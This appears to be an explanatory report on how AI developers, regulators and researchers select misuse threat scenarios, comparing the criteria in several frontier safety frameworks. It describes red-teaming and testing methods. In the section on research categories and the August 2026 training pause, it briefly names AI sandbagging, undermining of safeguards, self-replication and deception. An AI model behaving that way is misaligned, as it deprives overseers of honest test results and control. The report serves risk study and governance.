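# How Misuse Threat Models for AI Are Selected: Speculative and Capability-Grounded Scenarios

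## What a misuse threat model is and why scenarios must be chosen

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails is misusing it, whereas a chatbot that gives an honest user bad medical advice has malfunctioned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, also distinguishes misuse from systemic risks, such as effects on employment, which come from the widespread use of AI even when no one intends harm.

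Developers, government institutes and outside researchers record the AI misuse they anticipate in threat models. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how, to whom, and what the AI system would contribute. A threat scenario is one specific combination of actor, target, method and harm within that model. For example, a threat model might cover criminals who use language models to defraud people by email. One scenario within it is a small gang sending fake invoices to the accounts staff of mid-sized firms, in a language none of its members speaks. A single AI system permits far more scenarios than anyone can study, so people pick a few, and their choices determine which dangers get tests, safeguards and laws.

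### The parts of a threat model

Phishing, the sending of messages that pose as something trustworthy in order to get money or passwords, makes a convenient example because it is old, common and well understood. Bengio and colleagues print a specimen from an AI system: an email to a researcher that compliments a recent paper, proposes a collaboration and offers a link to the project details. One way of filling in a threat scenario around such an email is this:

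| Part | Question | In the phishing example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | Who does it? | A fraudster with ordinary computer skills |
| Intent | What does the actor want? | Login details, to use or to sell |
| Target | Against whom? | A researcher and, through the researcher, a university |
| Method | By what path? | A personalised email with a link to a false page |
| Harm | What damage follows? | Stolen accounts, lost money, exposed data |
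| Contribution of AI | What does the system add? | Fluent, tailored text, quickly and for many targets |

The bottom row is the hardest to fill in. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises developers to list every task in the chain that leads to the harm and note how relevant the model is to each one. For phishing, the chain runs from choosing a victim, through writing and sending the message, to turning a stolen account into money. A language model plainly helps with writing the message, but helps much less with turning the account into money. NIST adds that criminals may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model, which is why analysts speak of marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what the actor could do without it.

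The top row, the actor, matters just as much. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) complains that risk assessments of AI models routinely leave the actor implicit, and proposes describing the actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. The complaint is fair. A model that writes good English gives almost no help to a professional swindler who already writes it well, but a great deal to a beginner who doesn't, so a test of the model's prose can't establish the size of the risk unless the assessment also specifies who would be using the model.

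### Where the practice comes from

Threat modelling came to AI from computer security. Shostack, in *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, names Edward Amoroso's 1994 work on attack trees as one of the better-known early attempts to give it structure. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave every product team at Microsoft a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiability (a user's ability to deny an act), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team would go through its product's design category by category before looking for flaws in the code. Kohnfelder and Garg also defined a threat as a potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on the system, a vulnerability as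 the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack as what an intruder does to exploit the flaw.

Even this orderly procedure involved choosing which threats to address. Some denial-of-service threats are so hard to prevent that Kohnfelder and Garg thought a team could reasonably leave them unaddressed in many cases, as long as it identified them and explained why.

Software threat modelling applies only partly to AI misuse. STRIDE covers attacks on a product, and the product's design limits what an analyst has to consider. In misuse, the attacker uses the product to harm someone else, so a language model's design gives an analyst little idea of where to look. Later security frameworks, such as MITRE ATT&CK, describe how attackers operate, but Zhang points out that they were built retrospectively from observed behaviour. There is no such record for an unreleased model.

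The other half of the tradition comes from national security, where military planners have always had to prepare for attacks without precedent. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* describes force planning in which planners first identify the capabilities a country would need against a wide range of threats, and only then consider particular adversaries. It counters groupthink with historical analysis, red-teaming (testing a plan or system by acting as an adversary would) and "informed speculation". In this tradition, speculation is an accepted way to find what planners have missed.

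### Movie-plot threats

The best-known objection to this kind of planning comes from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who co-wrote a threat-modelling paper on smart cards in 1999. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried in public about crop dusters, contaminated milk and terrorist scuba divers. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) argued that defending against such stories "only works if we guess right". If a government spends billions on protecting subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money, and guarding the subways may even have led the attackers to choose the bus. In an essay carried by the New Internationalist, he defined a movie-plot threat as "an overly specific attack scenario".

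Each specific detail added to a scenario makes it less likely but more vivid, and readers tend to respond to the vividness. Suppose a plot depends on five independent events, each with a probability of 80 per cent. No single event looks doubtful, but the probability that all five happen is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent.

Schneier also explained why officials still plan this way. They want to do something visible, and they know that after an attack the public will ask why nobody protected that target. He would have spent the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot turns out to be. He also disagreed that the remedy for surprise is more imagination. Commenting on an exercise that had science fiction writers invent terrorist attacks, he argued that more imagination produces more movie plots and so more overestimation of risk (quoted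 in Boing Boing, 2009). In *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian*, he extended the criticism from terrorism to "any rare risk in the news".

For AI, this criticism applies most strongly to spending on defence, where a broad measure is often available. It applies less to testing, because a tester has to set a specific task and cannot test a model against "the broad threat of fraud". The criticism does rule out treating the vividness of a scenario as evidence for it.

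*Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009), a paper from the research organisation RAND, offers a way to consider novel threats without planning separately for each one. Planners first ask whether existing security work can cover a new threat as a "niche" case. AI-written phishing, for example, might well go to the people who already fight phishing. If the threat is too unusual for that, opens a significant new vulnerability, or is too probable or too damaging to count as a lesser case, planners rank it against the others by how easily an attacker could carry it out. Ease of execution counts for more than severity in this ranking, but someone who worries mainly about rare catastrophes would want the reverse.

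### Why nobody can study everything

The list of possible misuses of a general-purpose AI system has no natural end. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes an "almost endless universe" of possible malicious uses, and the first challenge NIST lists in managing misuse is that people can apply these models in fields the developer never considered. MIT's AI Risk Repository holds over 1,700 risks of all kinds, and the number of possible scenarios is larger still. If each of Zhang's six attributes had only three levels, they would yield 729 different actors (3^6), before anyone had chosen a target or a method. Most of those combinations would be uninteresting or implausible, but someone has to decide which ones are worth analysing.

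Some dangerous fields have few specialists, good experiments are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical to run. These limits make it necessary to select which scenarios to study, even if nobody describes this as a decision. NIST wants developers to record how they selected their threat profiles, which are roughly what this report calls threat models, and why they judged the coverage adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of companies' safety policies, recommends that one developer publish the risk models it did not prioritise along with those it did.

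Leaving a scenario out of a threat model can also do harm. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI voice system that intrudes on air traffic radio. If no one thinks of this danger, no one will test for it, and careful testing for other dangers won't help. Their example could pass for a movie plot, so the habit of imagining such plots, which Schneier distrusted, also helps catch omissions.

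### From candidate to evidence: the PPOu framework

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, proposed a framework for organizing the evidence about a misuse that someone has already thought of. They call the AI system X and the malicious use Y. The framework is named after its three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Before these comes a "stage 0", in which analysts look for candidate Ys. Goldstein and Sastry suggest five ways of doing so:

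1. ask experts in different fields;
2. study past incidents and misuses of related technologies, including earlier AI systems;
3. take an existing taxonomy of risks and drill down to specific applications;
4. consider what policymakers are worried about;
5. use threat-modelling methods to look for weak points in high-risk systems.

They do not rank the five, but the choice among them affects which scenarios are selected. Drawing on past incidents will repeatedly produce fraud scenarios, because fraud is what has happened. Relying on policymakers' worries reintroduces the public pressures that Schneier described.

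Plausibility means whether X can do Y at all, even once. Testers work out which skills Y requires, specify what would count as doing it, and then try, usually by red-teaming. They do not have to produce the full harm. Success at a similar but harmless task can be enough, and so can a near miss if later improvements to the model could plausibly close the gap. Testers must judge how close is close enough, because no standard measure exists. A positive result reduces uncertainty about feasibility but does not show whether the system would be useful to a criminal. A negative result is harder to interpret, because models have abilities that their makers discover only by trial and error, and a better prompt or an added tool may bring out what the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, where elicitation means trying to draw out the most a model can do.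 Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low.

At the performance stage, researchers assess how reliably, cheaply and easily a system performs a task compared with the alternatives. They use fixed sets of test questions, controlled experiments and estimates of what the system would be worth to a bad actor. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators letters from supposed constituents, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. For phishing, Goldstein and Sastry propose adding AI-written messages to the mock attacks that companies already use to train their staff. Such results reduce uncertainty about how useful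 a system would be, but they leave open who would actually try to misuse it, how defenders would respond, and whether behaviour in an experiment carries over to the real world.

At the observed-use stage, investigators examine whether people really use X for Y. They look at what the system is used for, by whom and how often, drawing on monitoring by AI companies, journalism, open-source investigations and incident databases. This evidence can contradict widely held expectations. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Studying observed use reduces uncertainty about people's intentions, which laboratory tests do little to resolve. However, covert misuse often goes undetected, detected cases may differ from undetected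 ones, and current evidence is a weak guide to how future models and criminals will behave.

In practice, testers don't always follow this order. Discovering a real-world misuse can lead them to return to the plausibility step with a Y they had never considered.

### Speculative, improbable, false

The stages also form a scale from speculative to capability-grounded scenarios. The key steps of a speculative scenario depend on capabilities or behaviour that no test or incident has yet shown. A scenario is capability-grounded when its key steps depend on what existing AI systems have done in measured tests. A scenario is speculative when someone has only thought of it, and it becomes more grounded as testers show that it is plausible and then measure performance. Observed use adds evidence that somebody wants to carry it out.

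AI-written phishing has moved a long way from speculative towards capability-grounded. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had talked with a 2024 OpenAI model for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77 per cent of the time. Incidents of AI-assisted fraud have also been documented, though there are no reliable figures on how often they happen. Few scenarios sit at a single point on this scale, because the strength of the evidence can differ from step to step. For example, there may be solid measurements of how well a model writes a phishing message, but none of whether a novice could run the whole fraud unaided.

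A scenario is speculative because of the state of the evidence and improbable because of the odds of the event, so it can be one without the other. Schneier objected to plots involving crop dusters and scuba gear because those particular plots were unlikely, though the equipment existed and everybody knew what it could do. A forecaster who predicted fluent machine-written scams before any model could write them was speculating, but was right.

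Whether a scenario is false is a separate question from whether it is speculative. The fear about Soviet codebreakers turned out to be a false forecast. But a failed test does not show that a scenario is false if the testers may not have drawn out everything the model could do, and a year in which a scenario does not happen does not refute it if someone gave it a one-in-a-hundred chance. Calling a scenario speculative therefore identifies which evidence is missing and is not an argument against the scenario.

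Professionals who choose misuse scenarios start in one of four ways. Some identify the most severe harms and work back to the paths that could lead to them. Some start from what current systems can do in tests and consider what a malicious user could do with those capabilities. Others start from misuse that companies, investigators and incident databases have already recorded. Others use models or expert forecasts to estimate risk from likelihood and severity, then rank scenarios by the result.

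## Starting from severe outcomes: the criteria that developers and regulators publish

In the RAND paper described above, Jackson and Frelinger ranked unusual threats mainly by how easily an attacker could carry them out. The largest AI companies start with severity. They publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for managing the most severe risks of their most advanced ("frontier") models. In these frameworks, they identify catastrophes that an AI system might help cause, then ask what abilities it would need. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published early versions in late 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had such a policy, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

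### Why start with the worst

Most safety rules follow accidents. When a bridge falls, engineers work out why, and the building code changes. This works only if society can absorb the accidents and small ones come before large ones. The Frontier Model Forum argues that neither condition holds for the worst AI risks, because the damage could be immediate or permanent and developers would usually see too few warning signs to react in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly states in a footnote that experience with released models is a good guide to existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before anyone has suffered it.

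Safeguards also take time to build. For models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, manual vetting of users exempted from that screening, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and controls against theft of the model. A company that started building these only after its tests found a dangerous capability would have to hold the model back until they were ready, or release it unprotected. OpenAI therefore starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a danger threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It wrote its current definition of a "Critical" cyberattack capability in April 2025, when by its own account none of its models could yet pose a severe risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the first model to meet that definition came some sixteen months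 later.

Calculating expected damages can also favour the worst cases. Anthropic does this by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding up the results. Suppose a type of fraud is certain to cost the public $1 billion next year, while an attack that would cost $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The attack's expected damage is $5 billion, five times that of the fraud. But the attack would not occur in 99 years out of 100, so anyone who chose scenarios from the news would have no reason to think of it. Anthropic can use the same reasoning to count harms that have no immediate victims. If an AI system sabotaged the organisation that used it, and so raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half, Anthropic would treat the expected harm as about half that of the catastrophe risk.

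These sums depend heavily on the 1 per cent. If the true figure is 0.01 per cent, the attack's expected damage falls to $50 million, a twentieth of the fraud's. There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes that could show which figure is closer. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that estimates of frontier risks are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from asking experts. A large enough imagined harm can outweigh almost any doubt about its probability, so a method that starts from severity needs another rule to exclude fanciful scenarios.

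Schneier's complaint about movie-plot threats seems to apply fully here, but the companies can partly answer his point about money wasted on the wrong target. They choose whole domains, such as biological weapons, and a filter that blocks help with dangerous biology can work against plots that nobody has imagined. Anthropic also expects that safeguards developed by studying a few risks closely will often partly work against others, and thinks that analysing many more risks would leave too little effort for each. Schneier also argued that vivid dangers seem more likely than they are, and the companies have only their selection criteria to guard against that.

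### Three sets of criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five of the company's criteria. OpenAI then measures that capability for each release its policy covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a set threshold. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The Frontier Model Forum describes four features of the risks for which frameworks are most useful. Anthropic publishes its criteria for prioritising threat models in an appendix to its February 2026 risk report.

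| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could it happen? | **Plausible**: someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables | **Credibility**: a credible pathway to extreme harm exists, even if the harm is unlikely | High likelihood, considered together with damage |
| How bad would it be? | **Severe**: a plausible threat model leads to death or grave injury for thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | **Severity and scale**: severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars | High potential damages, with no figure |
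| What does AI add? | **Net new**: with tools from about 2021 and no frontier AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with that actor or at that cost | **Heightened marginal risk**: the model does more than replace a similarly effective existing tool | A clear role for AI in creating risk beyond other technologies and background conditions |
| Is there time to react? | **Instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it from following | **Velocity and irreversibility**: effects could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible | How hard it is to get early warning and respond |
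| Can developers test for it? | **Measurable**: tests can closely track the potential for the harm | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| Does history support it? | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | The scenario survives a "sanity check" against historical analogies |
| Does the work help elsewhere? | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Whether addressing this threat prepares the company for other priority threats |

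A risk must meet every one of OpenAI's criteria to be put on the Tracked list. Anthropic weighs its considerations together, so a risk that is weak on one can still qualify. OpenAI's approach is easier for outsiders to challenge because they can ask which criterion a risk failed, rather than having to dispute an overall judgement.

The severity thresholds differ widely. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people and did little economic damage would fall well short of OpenAI's "thousands". It would also fall short of the 1,000 deaths at which Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic sets no number but uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack on the scale of the worst terrorist bombings could therefore fall outside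 all of these definitions. OpenAI says its high bar gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms under other policies.

An outcome can count as "net new" even if it has happened many times before. For example, a chemical attack by a person with basic training could qualify, although the same attack by a state would not, because the actor is different. Whether an outcome qualifies depends on the baseline, which OpenAI sets at the tools of about 2021.

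Requiring a scenario to be "plausible" excludes very little, because an identifiable causal pathway to mass death is easy to invent. Schneier's terrorists with crop dusters had one. The Frontier Model Forum sets a similar condition, but accepts that a risk can be credible and still unlikely. It notes that developers have only limited evidence about the pathways, and says that they must allow for realistic advances in capability without "becoming overly speculative". The Forum rightly distinguishes improbable scenarios from speculative ones and explicitly allows the improbable, but it gives no way to tell when speculation has become excessive. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether a scenario that needs a model two generations ahead belongs on the list.

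Anthropic's historical check comes closest to limiting speculative scenarios. The company gives lower priority to attacks that have been relatively rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. The check therefore depends on how good those reasons are. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, argues that the main barrier is currently scarce human expertise, which a sufficiently capable model could replace. Evidence could show that this explanation for the rarity of past attacks is wrong. If equipment or organisation turned out to be the real obstacle, the historical record would again count against the scenario.

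### Outcomes, capabilities and the law

Meta and Google DeepMind use different terms for the same task. Meta describes its approach as outcome-led, meaning that it names catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and looks for ways its models might contribute to them. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model's abilities could enable severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source of its own five criteria.

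The two approaches overlap. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start with a catastrophe and examine how frontier AI might enable it, or start with a model's abilities and project how someone might misuse them. Effective threat modelling, it says, typically does both. An ability is critical only in relation to some harm, so anyone who sets a critical capability level already has an outcome in mind. Each of OpenAI's thresholds likewise pairs something a model could do with the severe harm that could follow.

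Governments have also influenced which threats are modelled. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI system. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, the EU counts deliberate attacks as systemic risks.

When regulators fix the list of risks, developers have less discretion. A company that follows the Code must include harmful manipulation even if it fails one of the company's own tests. The NIST draft guideline on misuse risk instead leaves the selection to the developer and recommends recording the reasons. The EU's approach helps prevent developers from leaving out a risk for convenience, while NIST's can adapt more easily to a danger that no regulator has named, provided that the developer keeps an honest record.

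OpenAI now uses its Preparedness Framework alongside a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The governance framework covers the same four risks that the Code names. Its definition of systemic risk includes material contributions to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. The imaginary attack that killed 300 people would qualify. The threshold for property and economic losses is at least a hundred times lower than in the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

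That older framework may soon change, since OpenAI promised to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August. Three months later, the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its newest models, still listed the three Tracked Categories from April 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in force from July 2026, has the same four threat categories as the February risk report.

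### Biological weapons

Biological weapons meet every set of criteria. OpenAI can name a pathway, in which a model gives someone with basic technical training a kind of help that the tools of 2021 could not. It can also test for that help, at least indirectly. It estimates that if the ability to create a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones spread, it could cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. The lack of safeguards leaves little chance of remedy, which satisfies the last criterion.

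Two of Anthropic's four threat models concern chemical and biological weapons. In one, individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain weapons of known types. In the other, better-resourced teams develop new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic includes both even though in February 2026 it rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low with substantial uncertainty. It calls the second threat model inherently uncertain.

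Within this category, biology takes priority over chemistry. OpenAI's reason is that biological threats have the higher potential severity. Anthropic applies the same thresholds to both kinds of weapon, but its standard of harm also favors a focus on biology. For novel weapons, it is concerned with events whose consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. An infectious disease can spread from the people first exposed to millions of others. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so an attacker would need far more of it to do comparable damage. When threats are ranked by their worst credible outcome, that difference in scale can outweigh a greater likelihood of chemical attacks.

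OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the combined category. This saves effort, and general scientific ability probably rises in both fields together. However, a model that is unusually strong in chemistry and mediocre in biology could look safer than it is.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

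In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its Tracked list and into a new class, Research Categories, for dangers that it wants to study further, even though a nuclear explosion would clearly be severe. OpenAI reasoned that basic information about weapon design is public, but a would-be builder also needs fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise. It added that because much of that expertise is classified, nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

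OpenAI does not match these reasons to its five criteria, but the match is fairly clear. The physical obstacles limit how much AI could add, since a chatbot cannot supply fissile material. Secrecy makes the risk harder to measure, because a company cannot easily write a test or grade the answers when the correct answers are state secrets. Only the physical obstacles are a reason to think the danger is smaller, whereas secrecy is a reason for someone else, presumably a government, to do the testing. OpenAI does plan to work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk. In the meantime, it trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do.

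The 2026 governance framework puts nuclear and radiological weapons back on a formal list, as part of CBRN, but this changes little in practice. OpenAI repeats its reasoning about secrecy and physical barriers, says that it principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and defines its two higher CBRN danger tiers by those threats alone. Anthropic has no nuclear threshold, although it names weapons development among the fields in which automated research could upset the global balance of power. The Frontier Model Forum lists CBRN as a whole among the domains on which its members are reaching consensus. A reader who saw only that label might assume that developers examine all four kinds of weapon with equal care.

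### Mass persuasion

The treatment of persuasion is the most disputed of the three. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and set the Critical threshold at content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI said that it already prohibited using its products for political manipulation and investigated influence operations, that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm.

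The point about society is the weakest of these, because none of the five criteria concerns who is best placed to fix a problem. A pandemic also needs a response from society, and OpenAI's guidelines for Critical biological capabilities include contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness, but OpenAI still tracks biology. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion may well require a response from society, but that this does not release OpenAI from its own responsibility.

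The argument from the definition is stronger. OpenAI measures severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a campaign that shifts an election may cause none that an investigator could trace. Influence also tends to build gradually, which leaves time to notice and respond, and propaganda was cheap and plentiful before 2021. Excluding the influence operations seen so far therefore follows fairly naturally from the rules.

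The exclusion follows much less naturally for the capability that the first version described. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could talk people into violence or handing over access to a power station, and it is easy to see how that could lead to thousands of deaths. To exclude that capability, OpenAI would need to argue that it is implausible or that no test could measure it. OpenAI makes neither argument in its published explanation. It applies the definition to persuasion risks as a class, without separating ordinary propaganda from the extreme case.

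Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing usage rules. The Frontier Model Forum says that governments across the world generally recognise the dangers in these frameworks, whereas culture can shape how people see other AI risks. Few people defend nerve gas, for example, but governments may disagree about whether an influence campaign is election interference or public diplomacy. This suggests another reason why developers might prefer to handle persuasion outside these frameworks.

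Thirteen months after the removal, harmful manipulation appeared in OpenAI's governance framework because the EU Code lists it. The framework defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, which are CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. But it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no danger tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release would often work better than testing before it. The argument for monitoring has some merit, because many influence operations consist of ordinary political writing in bulk, and testing one piece of text reveals little about who will post thousands like it.

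### Where the lists part

The differences between the lists are easier to see together. In the table, the first two columns belong to the same company.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Frontier Model Forum, domains of consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included, with tiers | Two thresholds | Included |
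| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Included, but the higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats | No threshold | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Included, with tiers | No separate threshold | Included |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Included as "exploratory" | No threshold | Not included |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Part of autonomous behaviour |
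| AI that acts against its developer or user | Research Categories | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Part of autonomous behaviour |

Only biological and chemical weapons and the risks from AI research are firmly listed in every column. The most surprising gap is the absence of cyberattacks from Anthropic's column, since OpenAI, the EU and the industry body all list them. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that monitors how people use AI models in cyberattacks and helps to develop defences, but this work falls outside the four categories of its scaling policy.

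A possible explanation is that Anthropic's criteria favour prevention where a threat gives little early warning. Cyberattacks come in all sizes, so small ones may give warning of larger ones. Anthropic might also judge that few cyberattacks could meet its very high threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI has a lower threshold and considers the possibility of attacks on many critical systems at once, and it reaches the opposite result. Both positions are consistent with starting from severe outcomes, because the companies set different thresholds for severity and make different guesses about which threats could exceed them.

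### Does "measurable" leave out what is hard to test?

One objection to OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is that a risk is no less dangerous because nobody has devised a test for it. If anything, ignorance is a reason for more caution, and a company that tracks only what it can measure may measure some risks very well while missing more important ones. The requirement also weakens the incentive to build tests, since a developer that neglects to build one can cite its absence as a reason not to track the risk.

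The defence of requiring measurability is that a Tracked Category is used to determine when safeguards are needed. The Frontier Model Forum describes the frameworks as "if-then" structures, in which a developer must add safeguards or restrict a model if it reaches a certain ability. Without a test, the developer cannot establish the "if". The company would then either halt work on suspicion or, more probably, carry on as though the threshold weren't there. On this view, a danger must be measurable to be a Tracked Category, and untestable dangers need a different tool.

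OpenAI has five Research Categories: nuclear and radiological capabilities, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources), sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), and undermining safeguards. For each one, OpenAI commits to develop the threat models, advance the science of measurement, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It will also review the research periodically and consider whether a category should become a Tracked Category.

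This partly answers the objection, because a risk that is hard to measure is still named and researched, and it can later become a Tracked Category. Some Research Categories also have more concrete consequences. For example, if a model has reached a High or Critical threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI requires its case for the safeguards to hold up despite any ability or tendency it has found in the model to undermine them. But the Research Categories lack what makes tracking binding, which is measurement for every covered release and thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

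The OpenAI system card of November 2026 listed the same three Tracked Categories as the framework of April 2025, so none of the five Research Categories had been promoted to that list in 19 months. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its existing rules were not enough. It paused some training for two weeks and said that it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its concerns included deception and unauthorised access, which are close to the Research Category on undermining safeguards. At least in this case, a danger that had been too immature to track became urgent before OpenAI made it a Tracked Category.

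Dropping the requirement that a threat be measurable would not remove the difficulty. Anthropic's policy has no such requirement, and its threshold for automated research covers fields as varied as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, however, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Measurability therefore still affects what the company tests within a category it has already chosen. The advantage of this approach is that the untested fields remain listed in the policy, so readers can see that they are untested.

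OpenAI gave persuasion neither status in 2025. thezvi put the company's argument to OpenAI's o3 model, whose response called it coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the suggestion was sensible because a Research Category would have obliged OpenAI to work out whether the extreme capability in its first framework was plausible and how to measure it. The 2026 governance framework does something similar for harmful manipulation, defining it and promising further research, under a European rule.

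## Starting from what current models can do: red-teaming, tests and marginal risk

OpenAI treats measurability as one of five conditions. A stricter rule would take a misuse scenario seriously only if existing models have shown, in tests, abilities that would help with its key steps. The scenario of the gang that sends fake invoices in a foreign language would qualify, because testers can have a model write the invoices. A scenario that needs a model two generations ahead would not qualify yet.

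The best argument for starting from what current models can do is that a test can provide evidence against a scenario. If someone claims that a model lets beginners commit a fraud they could not manage before, researchers can give the model to some beginners and only a search engine to others. If both groups do equally well, that is evidence against the claim about that model, and the people working on it can turn to something else. No result today could provide such evidence against a scenario about a future model, since its supporters can always reply that the model does not exist yet.

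Testing also requires comparing a model with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that the same information is on the public internet. A researcher who looks only at a model's answers could reach the opposite conclusion about it from one who compares those answers with a web search.

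False alarms also do harm. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict test can restrict a useful model for no good reason, and that people may then distrust the tests when a real danger appears. They work at Pattern Labs, which builds security tests for AI models.

### From a scenario to a test

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision the test is meant to inform. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system's release and fears that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so no nuclear scenario is needed if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants.

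Next they specify the actor, here a developer who already works at the infrastructure site, and list the skills that the attack requires. They cross out programming and knowledge of the site because an insider already has both; the remaining list would be different for an outsider. They then give priority to skills whose absence currently stops attackers, that make up the hardest part of the work, or that would let one attacker do far more. In this example, they choose the ability to move through the organisation's network unnoticed.

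Testers then set a threshold for that skill. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are convenient to measure, clearly linked to the threat, and plain enough for experts to agree on whether a model has passed. They want arguments about a threshold to happen before the test, because otherwise a developer with a product to release could start disputing it after seeing the score.

Testers usually can't run the dangerous task, so they use a safer task as a proxy. OpenAI has two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated proxies, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower checks on those results and can include laboratory studies, outside evaluations and red-teaming by human experts.

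Red-teamers change their approach as they learn, so they can find things that a fixed set of questions would miss. However, their results depend on who they are, who employs them (discussed in a later section) and how long they try. Red-teamers may be looking for dangerous abilities or for weaknesses in the safeguards. To measure ability, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, whereas red-teamers testing safeguards need the refusals and filters in place.

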